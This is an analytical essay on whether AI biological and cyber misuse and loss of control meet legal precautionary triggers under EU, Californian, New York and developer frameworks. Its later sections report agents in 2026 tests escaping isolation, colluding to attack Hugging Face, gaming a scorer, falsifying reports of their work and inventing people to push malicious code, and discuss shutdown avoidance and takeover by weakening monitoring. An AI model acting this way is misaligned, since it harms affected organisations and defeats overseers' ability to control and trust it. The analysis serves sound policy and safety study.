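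The Californian definition does not require harm to be irreversible. It covers death, which is permanent, but also serious injuries that may heal and destroyed property that an insurer may pay for. The duties are also milder than a ban, since large developers only have to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

SB 53 has a second trigger for events that have already occurred, which it calls critical safety incidents. Loss of control of a model counts if even one person is injured. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception of this kind counts even if nobody is injured, so California can learn about some warnings that the EU definition would miss.

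The RAISE Act, as passed by New York's legislature in June 2025, used a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It would also have forbidden a developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

### OpenAI's five criteria

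Developers' own policies contain triggers too. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set five criteria for deciding which dangerous capabilities the company would track most closely:

1. **Plausible:** someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. **Measurable:** tests can show how close a model is to having the capability.
3. **Severe:** the harm could mean thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
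4. **Net new:** people could not have caused the same harm, at that scale or cost, without frontier AI.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible can repair it.

A risk had to meet all five. Irreversibility could not make up for a lack of severity, as it can under Rio, but a sudden harm qualified even if people could repair it later. Option value helps explain why sudden harms were treated this way. A company can withdraw a technology at the first sign of trouble only if the damage arrives slowly enough to notice, whereas a sudden harm is done before the company learns that the model is dangerous.

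The requirement that a risk be measurable is harder to defend as precaution, because precaution is meant for cases where the science is incomplete, such as a severe threat that nobody knows how to test for. For such threats, OpenAI kept a second list of capabilities for further research, but only the tracked capabilities had thresholds that required safeguards before release or, at the highest level, during development.

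The same version of OpenAI's framework stopped tracking persuasion, which the EU Code covers under harmful manipulation. The Code therefore covers some gradual damage to public debate that OpenAI left to its other policies.

Anthropic used similar figures in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, which gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe. An attack that killed 500 people would be ten times California's threshold but below either company's figures.

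### The triggers compared

| Rule | Damage condition | Irreversibility | Evidence required | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, systemic risk | Significant impact on the EU market from reach or from harm to health, safety, security, rights or society | Not mentioned | Effects that are actual or reasonably foreseeable | Assess and reduce the risk |
| Code of Practice | Same as the AI Act, with four risks always included | One of six contributing traits, in the looser sense | Tests, risk models and extrapolated trends, with a safety margin | Proceed only if the risk is acceptable |
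| AI Act, serious incident | Death, serious harm, breach of rights obligations, or disrupted infrastructure | Required for infrastructure only, together with seriousness | Harm that has occurred, and a direct or indirect link to the AI system | Report to the authorities |
| SB 53, catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Not mentioned | A foreseeable and material risk | Publish and follow a risk framework |
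| SB 53, critical safety incident | From one injury upwards, or no injury if a model deceives its developer | Not mentioned | An event that has occurred | Report to the state |
| OpenAI's framework (April 2025) | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | An alternative to sudden harm, in addition to severity | A plausible causal path and a way to measure the capability | Safeguards once a model reaches a threshold |

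The rules about forecast harm are the closest to precaution, and they leave most of the forecasting to the developer. The rules about past events are much easier to enforce, because an authority can establish that a person died or a substation burned down. But although a report within two days may help a government contain the next incident, it comes too late if the first one is an epidemic.

### What numbers settle

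A numerical threshold is most useful after harm has occurred. If an attack kills 60 people, a developer in California cannot argue that the harm was too small to count, and no judge has to weigh Preston's eight factors. Companies can also plan around a number more easily than around the word "serious".

A numerical threshold is less decisive before the event. It identifies which scenarios are large enough to count, but someone still has to decide whether the risk of one is "foreseeable and material". The two earlier threats were a 1 in 2 chance of killing 20 people and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of killing 10 million. If nobody else is seriously hurt and the property damage is small, the first falls outside California's definition however likely it is. The second is far above the threshold for deaths, but a court might find the chance too small to be material. A regulator could therefore find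 no catastrophic risk in either case.

Numerical thresholds also exclude harms that aren't measured in deaths or dollars. If a model helped someone corrupt a country's civil registry beyond repair, the damage might not injure 50 people or destroy $1 billion of property. It could still meet the EU's infrastructure test if the registry counts as critical infrastructure. Because California's threshold applies to single incidents, three separate attacks that each killed 40 people would not meet it, despite causing 120 deaths in total. In its climate opinion, by contrast, the International Court of Justice considered accumulated harm.

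A relative threshold can produce equally odd results. Under the European Commission's draft, damage to property is serious if the owner can no longer use it for its intended purpose, and the loss should exceed 5% of the purchase price. That minimum is €20 for a €400 laptop and €100 million for a €2 billion power station. According to a footnote, authorities should generally consider the scale and monetary value of the harm, so a broken laptop would presumably not have to be reported.

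The AI Act also uses the amount of computation in training as a stand-in for danger. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, or basic steps of arithmetic. Anyone with the training records can check this before the model does any harm. But in a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter warned that the threshold might soon cover too many models. They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have the chapter's duties, while some estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to update the threshold and explore ones based on capabilities.

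The Code already requires developers to define tiers of risk by what a model can do, at least for the four risks that every signatory must assess. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level. Developers can test whether a model has reached a tier before anyone is hurt, whereas deaths can be counted only afterward. The test result is then a proxy for harm, and its value depends largely on whether the model would behave the same way when a real attacker used it.

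## Whether biological and cyber misuse of AI meets the trigger

Misuse means deliberately using an AI model to do harm. Biological attacks and cyberattacks happened long before frontier AI, so nobody has to show from theory that these hazards exist, as the collider's critics had to do for the hazards they alleged. The dispute is about how much AI adds to the existing hazards.

### A deliberate epidemic

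An epidemic started on purpose could cross borders within weeks, kill millions of people, as COVID-19 did, and leave behind a disease that never goes away. The damage would be extremely serious on most of Preston's factors in *Telstra*, and the deaths would be irreversible under any definition.

Some biological attacks would be much smaller. Anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, so an attack with it might kill a few people and then end. Those deaths would also be irreversible, but Sunstein would probably require a larger loss before calling for special precautions.

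Jared Kaplan, chief scientist of the American company Anthropic, said that someone could use Claude Opus 4, a model the company released in 2025, to try to make "something like COVID or a more dangerous version of the flu". According to a press report copied on Longterm Wiki, he added that the company's modelling suggested this "might be possible". His statement might be enough under *Hormones* because he is a qualified source, but under *Pfizer* a court would ask for the data.

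### The laboratory trial

The best public data come from an experiment that included models from the same series. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus isn't known to cause disease. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

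Four of the 77 people in the AI group completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group, who worked without AI (6.6%). On one core task, growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a gap just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Yet both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

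So few people finished that the main result is weak evidence either way. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI makes success less likely, to 2.62.

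Suppose novices have a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of starting an epidemic that kills 10 million people, and AI multiplies that chance by the same factor.

*Extra expected deaths per year = (factor − 1) × 1/10,000 × 10,000,000*

The middle estimate of 1.42 gives 420 extra deaths a year, the top of the range gives 1,620, and the bottom gives 260 fewer. A modest factor can matter a great deal when the harm is so large. But the 1 in 10,000 chance is invented. If the real chance were one in a million, the middle estimate would give about four extra deaths a year, and the trial provides no evidence about which chance is closer to the truth.

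The trial was also easier than a real attack, in which the attacker would have to obtain the materials, set up a laboratory and join the separate tasks into one project. But the models used are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case. Apparently nobody has published a similar trial with 2026 models.

Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without, both far too high. That counts against the view of Druzin and colleagues that alarm among leading experts is enough to meet the trigger, because the experts on AI biology were sincere and well informed and still overestimated what novices could do in a laboratory.

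### What developers have found since

Newer evidence comes mostly from AI companies. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known weapons, while CB-2 concerns new ones. Anthropic (2026) treats Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September 2026, and a small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

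A developer can treat a model as having reached a threshold without establishing that it has. For Haiku 5.5, Anthropic ran only automated tests, without the human experts and participants it uses for its most capable models. Hong and colleagues concluded that strong results on such tests may overstate how useful a model is in a real laboratory. A regulator who relied on the CB-1 label alone would be citing Anthropic's precaution as evidence of danger. To satisfy *Pfizer*, the regulator would need to examine the tests behind the label and explain why they indicate a risk to actual people.

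Anthropic's conclusion that its Mythos 5 model falls short of CB-2, the company's threshold for new weapons, offers limited reassurance. *Claude Fable 5*, the model's June 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks), calls this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It adds that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic had already made CB-2 harder to reach. By his account, the threshold used to cover significant help to attackers in general and now covers only a model that can stand in for scarce, world-leading specialists. If he is right, Mythos 5 might well have crossed the older threshold.

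Outsiders would also have trouble checking the judgement. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, which examines the public evidence on a later model, notes that Anthropic depends on evaluations that need a lot of human labour. Few regulators could repeat those evaluations.

### Attacks on computer networks

The damage from a cyberattack depends heavily on the target. A company that restores its files from backups within a week has suffered damage that is reversible and perhaps not very serious. If the attackers publish patients' medical records, nobody can make them secret again. If they shut down a hospital and patients die, the damage is serious and irreversible. An attack on a chemical works could pollute a river, which would clearly fit the Rio wording. A court would therefore have to ask which systems AI helps people attack.

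The evidence on that question is stronger for cyber misuse than for biological misuse. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network that requires 32 steps to take over. It estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all the steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

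*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a month later a newer version finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulation, which no model had managed before, in 3 of 10. The second simulation matters more for the damage condition because it involves industrial equipment, whose failure can injure people.

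In November 2025, the institute estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. Two newer models then performed better than the shorter estimate predicted. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* cautions that this could be a new trend or a single jump.

These simulations were easier than most real targets because nobody was defending the networks and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

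On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had critical cyber capabilities. By 1 September it had enough evidence to place Astra at the Critical level of its Preparedness Framework, the first model placed there. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and exploit them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. In tests with experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

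OpenAI ran the evaluation itself, and a company might exaggerate a model's power to impress customers. But the designation had a drawback for the company, which delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. Other OpenAI agents had broken into a real company's systems during an earlier test, so the danger extends beyond simulations.

### Precaution or prevention

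OpenAI tightened its controls in August as a precaution, because it could not rule out a dangerous capability, but by September it was responding to a capability it had measured. If the harm itself had also been measured, the case would have become one of prevention. Even then, as Schuijers (2023) notes in *Responding to Ecological Uncertainty in the Context of Climate Change*, *Telstra* would call for preventive measures.

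Attacks on weakly defended networks are already close to a case for prevention rather than precaution, because the tests show that a model can do the damage and the main unknown is how many attackers will get hold of one. Much more is uncertain about attacks on well-defended hospitals or power grids. In biology the uncertainty is more basic, because nobody has established that AI gets a novice past the hardest laboratory steps.

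Schuijers suggests that decision-makers ask what kind of uncertainty they face and how much, because the right response depends on both. Another laboratory trial, with newer models and more participants, could reduce much of the uncertainty about biological misuse, which is a reason to favour measures that allow time for research and fund it. The uncertainty about cyberattacks concerns how attackers and defenders will behave, which laboratory trials can't settle in advance, so it makes more sense to control who gets access to the models and monitor how they use them.

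### The case that the threat is too small

A developer could argue that AI models' measured help with biology is too small to count as a threat. If YouTube helped the novices in the trial more than any AI model did, and nobody invokes the precautionary principle against YouTube, it seems odd to invoke it against the models.

Australian courts have nevertheless taken small contributions to large threats seriously. In the New South Wales Land and Environment Court's *Gray v Minister for Planning and Others* (2006), Justice Pain considered the precautionary principle in a case about greenhouse gases from a proposed coal mine. Customers cause most of the emissions from a mine's coal by burning it, much as users would cause the harm from an AI model. Schuijers also argues that precaution should consider how degraded an environment already is. One case she discusses concerned logging in an endangered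 possum's habitat after a bushfire had made the surviving forest more important. By the same reasoning, a little help from AI matters more if equipment gets cheaper and the other obstacles to making a virus disappear.

The comparison with coal is limited, though, because scientists know that burning coal warms the climate, while the trial does not rule out that AI gave the novices no help at all. The better answer to the developer is that the trial tested old models and could easily have missed a large effect.

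Developers also argue that a model that finds a flaw for an attacker can find it for the system's owner, who can then fix it. The AI Security Institute agrees that these capabilities could greatly improve defence. Under Preston's approach, such benefits would mostly affect the choice of measure. They could also affect the trigger if defenders fixed flaws faster than attackers found them, because the threat would then shrink. That seems more likely for a large bank than for a small hospital that is years behind on its software updates.

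The developers' strongest argument is that safeguards already deal with the threat. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its 5.1 models describes one model released in two forms. The form for general use, Claude Fable 5.1, has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI believes its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" from Astra. In tests of attempts to get round its rules, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor.

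A refusal rate of 91.5% still lets through about one attempt in twelve. If attempts were independent, someone who made 20 would have an 83% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.915<sup>20</sup>). Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other protections, including filters outside the model and stricter limits for suspicious accounts. But the calculation shows that refusals alone would not make the threat negligible. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may also slow or stop legitimate work, even work unrelated to security.

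Safeguards that a developer can adjust are a form of adaptive management. Schuijers describes how a Queensland court was satisfied that work on the Carmichael coal mine could begin under adaptive management, even though nobody knew what the mine would do to nearby springs. Later modelling predicted harm above the permitted limit, and the state barred the company from starting underground operations until it could show that it was complying with its approval. A government could likewise order a developer to restrict or switch off a model that runs on the developer's own servers.

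### Publishing the weights

Such an order would achieve very little once the developer had published the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that anyone with suitable computers can use to run it. People around the world would have copies that nobody could recall. Filters on the developer's servers would not apply to those copies, and users could retrain them to stop refusing harmful requests. The result would be much the same if thieves stole the weights and distributed them.

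Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, but it is not itself irreversible damage in the sense of the Rio wording, because permanent copies do no harm if nobody ever uses the model to hurt anyone. A regulator still has to show that the model threatens serious or irreversible damage. Publication makes this easier to show, since manageability is one of Preston's factors and a published model is much harder to manage.

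Publishing a model's weights also removes the developer's best reason for not waiting. In the option value example, deploying immediately was better than waiting only if withdrawal was cheap enough, and published weights cannot be withdrawn at any price. A few months of tests and limited access should also teach people a good deal about what a model can do.

Delay has a further benefit against cyberattacks, because defenders who have the model to themselves for six months can find and fix many of the flaws that attackers would have used. Biological vulnerabilities can't be fixed as quickly, although governments could use the time to stockpile vaccines and tighten checks on who can order DNA.

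Open publication has advantages. Researchers can study a model that they run themselves, and hospitals can use one without sending patients' records to another company. A release also adds little danger if equally capable weights are already public, so the first release at each level of capability matters most. The first open release at Anthropic's CB-1 level may come soon, if it hasn't already. Anthropic treats even its small Haiku 5.5 as having reached that level, so reaching it probably no longer takes the largest models.

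### The result under each text

The table assumes that Rio's wording extends to human health, as it did in *Telstra*.

| Threat | Rio as read in *Telstra* | EU precautionary principle | Wingspread |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps a novice make a known pathogen | Met | Probably met | Met |
| AI helps experts design a new pathogen | Probably met | Doubtful on the public evidence | Met |
| AI attacks hospitals, water plants or similar targets | Met, or a case for prevention where defences are weak | Met | Met |
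| AI steals money and harms nobody's health | Not met | Not met | Not met |

The experts in *Telstra* agreed unanimously that there was no danger, but experts have not agreed on this about AI and known pathogens. The company that makes the models takes the danger seriously, and the only large trial weakly suggests that AI gives some help. Bateman and Cashmere report that Preston also wanted adequate scientific evidence of a risk before anyone acts on it. Together, the trial and the developers' tests probably provide enough evidence to justify modest measures.

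A government that owed a duty under this approach would have to decide whether biological or cyber misuse of AI threatens serious or irreversible damage. In a 2022 case that Schuijers describes, the Federal Court of Australia held that a minister's delegate had erred by identifying threats to the Tasmanian masked owl without deciding whether they were serious or irreversible. Under the same rule, a strategy paper that only listed AI misuse among other risks would not be enough.

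Schuijers doubts that courts make developers show that a threat is negligible, as Preston's approach requires, because that is nearly impossible to prove when the science is uncertain. She thinks the precautionary principle in practice lowers the standard of proof for whoever alleges the threat. On either view, a developer that has tested its safeguards and kept control of its model can offer both as evidence. A developer that wants to publish the weights of a similar model can only argue that the model's help with misuse is negligible in itself, or that people can already get that help elsewhere.

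Under EU law, an authority would need an expert assessment of the trial and the newer tests. It would not need to know how much help turns a failed attempt into a successful one, just as the Commission did not need to know how many bees a colony could lose. The assessment could support limits on access and a temporary bar on publishing the weights of models that reach the CB-1 level, but it would hardly support taking a general-purpose model off the market when filters might achieve the same aim. For new pathogens, the main public finding is Anthropic's own conclusion that its models fall short. An authority that disagreed would struggle to give the scientific reasons that *Pfizer* requires, because the company holds most of the data.

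The evidence on cyberattacks might count as "solid and convincing" even by the standard in *Bayer*. But an attack that only steals money from bank accounts would still not meet the trigger, and would fall under the AI Act's rules on systemic risk instead.

Developers would find the Wingspread burden of proof much harder to meet. OpenAI claims to have reduced the risk sufficiently, which is a much weaker claim than saying Astra is harmless. Probably no developer could show that its frontier model is harmless, but a university that teaches undergraduates to grow cells couldn't show that its teaching is harmless either.

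## Whether loss of control over AI meets the trigger

Loss of control occurs when people cannot stop or correct AI systems in time, and unlike misuse, it does not require an attacker. The damage could range from a break-in at one company, which has already happened, to human extinction, which some researchers expect and others dismiss. The evidence for these two outcomes is so different that a court would have to judge them separately.

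### The argument from extinction

Druzin and colleagues found a gap in the literature on whether international law obliges states to address AI as a threat to human existence. Their own argument that it does has five steps:

1. People might lose control of an AI system more intelligent than they are, and humanity could die out as a result. There would be no second attempt.
2. Experts disagree about how likely this is, but generally accept that the probability is above zero.
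3. So many leading experts are alarmed that there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage.
4. Precaution is a general principle of international law and applies outside environmental law too.
5. States therefore may not wait for scientific certainty, and their duty to protect life requires them to regulate AI.

Extinction would meet any damage condition, however a court read "serious" or "irreversible". But for AI to cause extinction, people would have to lose control of the system and its goals would have to conflict with theirs. Druzin and colleagues do not count loss of control as a catastrophe if the system happens to promote human welfare, although people would still lose much of their power to decide.

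A probability of harm above zero adds very little to the argument, since even R&D Orange No. 17, the imaginary food additive, has one. Surveys of researchers are better evidence, although accounts of them differ. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, writes that a majority of AI experts see at least a 10% chance of extinction or something equivalent. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that roughly 40% see more than a 10% chance of catastrophe. It also cites Roman Yampolskiy, who estimates a 99% chance of an existential catastrophe, and Yann LeCun, who considers the chance effectively zero.

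### Alarm as evidence

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the experts' "level of alarm" meets the Rio threshold. Alarm doesn't show how bad the damage would be, and nobody disputes that extinction would be bad enough. Alarm could only help meet the knowledge condition, and for that courts look at the reasons behind the worry. The AI researchers who have signed public warnings know far more about their subject than the residents in *Telstra* did, so their fears deserve more weight. But under *Pfizer*, a court would still require the data behind those fears, as it would for Kaplan's warning about biological weapons.

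Ethics Unwrapped, an educational site at the University of Texas, separates the two conditions more carefully. It considers the damage condition "surely met" but questions whether the scientific knowledge is sufficient, because experts disagree so strongly. This gives disagreement a little too much weight. Experts normally disagree strongly in cases where precaution applies, and the Council could lawfully ban virginiamycin against the advice of its own scientists.

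Druzin and colleagues also weaken their case by classifying extinction from AI as a risk whose existence scientists dispute, rather than one they accept but cannot quantify. The German Federal Constitutional Court faulted the collider's critic for relying on a risk whose existence was disputed.

Their best comparison is with the climate negotiations of 1991, when Vanuatu's ambassador warned on behalf of small island states that "the proof, we fear, will kill us". The scientific consensus was weaker then, and few people would now say that those states should have waited. But scientists had already been measuring the rise in carbon dioxide for decades and could explain how it warms the air. With AI, people still disagree about whether anyone will build a system capable of permanently escaping control.

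The right to life does not solve this problem either. Druzin and colleagues show that the duty to protect life covers threats that no human causes, such as natural disasters, and threats from private companies. They also show that some human rights bodies consider dangers that are years away. In *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), the UN Human Rights Committee looked at the effects of rising seas 10 to 15 years in the future. The European Court of Human Rights has applied the duty to a waste site and a reservoir that merely had the potential to kill. In all these cases, however, people knew the hazard existed. When residents near a Swiss power station challenged the renewal of its licence in 1997, the same court required them to show a "specific, grave, and imminent danger", and they could not.

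### Theories about goals and shutdown

The best-known theory of how people might lose control of AI starts with a harmless goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of a very capable AI system instructed to make as many paper clips as possible. He argues that almost any goal gives a system reasons to keep running, to keep its goal unchanged and to acquire resources. The paper clip system would make no more paper clips if someone switched it off, so it has a reason to prevent a shutdown, perhaps by copying itself to other computers, although nobody gave it that aim.

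This theory would meet the German court's requirements for theory-based warnings better than the atto-quasar theory. It is coherent, its supporters have answered objections in print, and it doesn't contradict established science. The requirement that others be able to check the chain of causes is harder to meet. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) explains that even indirect ways of getting empirical evidence typically require building powerful AI, which increases the danger if the danger is real. Its analysis assumes an AI agent capable of arbitrarily powerful optimisation and takes no position on whether such agents are realistic, which a court would want addressed.

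Some researchers have tried to put numbers on each step. The author of *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) breaks the argument into premises, assigns a probability to each, and arrives at a chance above 10% of an existential catastrophe by 2070. Tokson suggests a similar method with three components:

*P(extinction) = P(someone builds a system far more capable than people) × P(its goals conflict with ours, if so) × P(humanity dies out, if both)*

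Someone who gives each component a 50% chance gets 12.5%, while someone who gives each a 10% chance gets 0.1%, which is 125 times lower. Neither holds an extreme view about any single component, and neither can easily prove the other wrong. This may explain much of the disagreement among experts, and it means evidence about even one component is valuable.

### What agents did in July 2026

Two incidents in July 2026 provided some evidence of this kind. Both involved AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves.

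Between 7 and 13 July, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that they spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI redacted parts of the report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions the report identifies.

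*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents found a way to cheat on every task in the test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the automated scorer accept the results. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, describes what surprised her in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the scorer. Some risked failing their own tasks to help the group. About 7% of the records the investigators examined contained false accounts of what an agent had done.

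Later that month, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 carried out 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused.

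Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs, but that rate is a poor guide to how often it would do so elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because some agents found and used what earlier ones had left behind. AISI had also allowed internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution. Yet agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

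Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI and a second testing organisation found cases in which models tried to compromise outside systems and sometimes succeeded. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Its staff ended all the runs within an hour of the first alert, but the misbehaviour had begun three days earlier.

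### How far the incidents support the larger fear

The July incidents did repairable damage, and on the published facts a court would not call it serious. The incidents' importance depends on whether they are early signs of something worse. The table sets out the theory's chain of events leading to extinction, with the evidence for each step.

| Part of the chain | Evidence |
|---|---|
| AI systems use means that nobody authorised | Observed in both incidents |
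| They deceive people or falsify records | Observed, though the deception of the maintainer failed and the false records were fairly easy to spot |
| Separate systems cooperate against the limits people set | Observed, on a large scale at OpenAI |
| People cannot stop them | Not observed, though both incidents lasted for days |
| They gain lasting control of a company or a government | Forecast only |
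| Humanity dies out | Forecast only |

The evidence for the first three parts is new. AISI says deception in pursuit of a goal was "largely theoretical" until recently. In 2024, when California's legislature was considering an AI safety bill, the industry group Chamber of Progress dismissed models spinning out of control as a nightmare with "no basis in reality". That claim is still defensible for extinction, but no longer for agents that ignore their limits.

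Cotra goes much further. She writes that, compared with the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects that within six months agents will probably be able to run a hidden operation inside an AI company. Such an operation might then recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring until it controlled the company and governments and armies depended on it. Cotra saw the evidence at first hand, so her opinion deserves attention. But the 50% is an impression, as "feels" indicates, and the investigation covered only what the agents did in one week, so it could not test what companies and governments would do over the following years.

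The agents' motives also support two conclusions. In both incidents they were trying to complete a test. Supporters of the theory see this as what Bostrom predicted, because an ordinary goal led to deception and theft of information that nobody had asked for. A sceptic could reply that an agent whose only goal is to pass a test has no use for power once the test is over. The agents that sacrificed their own results for the group are harder for the sceptic to explain, although they may only have been copying how people behave in teams.

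In the neonicotinoid case, the Commission did not need to know how many bees a colony could lose. A regulator might similarly act on evidence of small escapes from control without knowing how many steps separate them from a large one. The comparison works well for an incident in which agents disable a hospital, because the agents in the July incidents already had the hacking skills and ignored the limits. It works much less well for extinction, because experts dispute whether today's misbehaviour has any connection with that outcome, whereas everyone accepted that colonies depend on their bees.

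### Sceptics about the evidence

In *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat*, McGinnis (2022) argues that existential risks from AI are neither imminent nor probable, and that regulators therefore couldn't tell which research is dangerous. He adds that rules in one country might strengthen hostile countries, and that nobody could verify an international agreement. He would subsidise AI research that poses no existential threat, so that people learn more about the dangers.

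He is still right that there is no consensus, but this does not defeat a precautionary principle, which exists for cases where consensus is lacking. The Rio wording also does not require a threat to be imminent. His practical objection is weaker now than it was in 2022, because the July incidents point to specific problems a regulator could address, such as agents with internet access and tests that nobody monitors while they run. The subsidies he proposes could themselves count as a cost-effective precaution.

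Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more fundamental objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They see only three ways to justify a probability to someone who doubts it. A forecaster can count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. A forecaster can calculate from a reliable model, as astronomers do for asteroids, but no such model exists for AI. The third way is personal judgement, and the results vary widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and a quarter of the AI experts put it at 12% or more. The median forecaster with a strong record put it at 0.38%.

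Forecasters' records on other questions don't show whose estimate of the risk from AI to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is perfect except that she never gives a probability below 1%, even for events with a one in a million chance. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that a fully accurate forecaster would score better. They also suspect that experts' estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to study it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were the least worried. Learning about AI safety may make people more worried, or people who are already worried may be more likely to learn about it.

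Tokson replies that governments have long regulated dangers they could not quantify, including pandemics and genetic modification. He also thinks each component of the AI risk has some historical precedent. Computers already outperform people at chess, existing systems have pursued goals their makers didn't intend, and invasive species have wiped out native ones. These precedents make the risk more plausible but do little to narrow the range of estimates, and he concedes that AI is more uncertain than the other dangers he discusses. He recommends maximin, but under Gardiner's conditions that rule applies only to realistic threats, so it cannot be used to show that loss of control is realistic.

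*Big Bang, Low Bar* compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after engineers had warned NASA against the launch. The engineers had no large statistical trials either and had to rely on expert judgement, but they could point to a particular seal and to damage on earlier flights. Until this summer, people who warned about loss of control over AI had much less of such specific evidence.

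The legal triggers set a lower standard than Narayanan and Kapoor do. The Council banned virginiamycin without calculating how many patients would die, and Preston's standard in *Telstra* was roughly scientific plausibility. Unreliable probabilities therefore don't prevent the trigger from being met. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to explain a restriction to the people it burdens, and EU judges similarly ask for adequate scientific support and reasons. Replacing "10%" with "plausible" would not explain the restriction. A government would also need some idea of the probability later, when deciding how much people should give up to reduce the risk.

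### Serious incidents and extinction under each text

Suppose agents spread to computers their operators cannot reach and shut down several hospitals, and patients die before anyone can remove the agents. Such a threat would probably meet the trigger in the Rio wording as read in *Telstra*. Deaths are irreversible, models have already taken over simulated networks, and the July incidents show that agents sometimes act without permission. A developer could argue that such threats are manageable, since AISI stopped its agents quickly. But AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. That evidence would make it hard for a developer to show that the threat is negligible.

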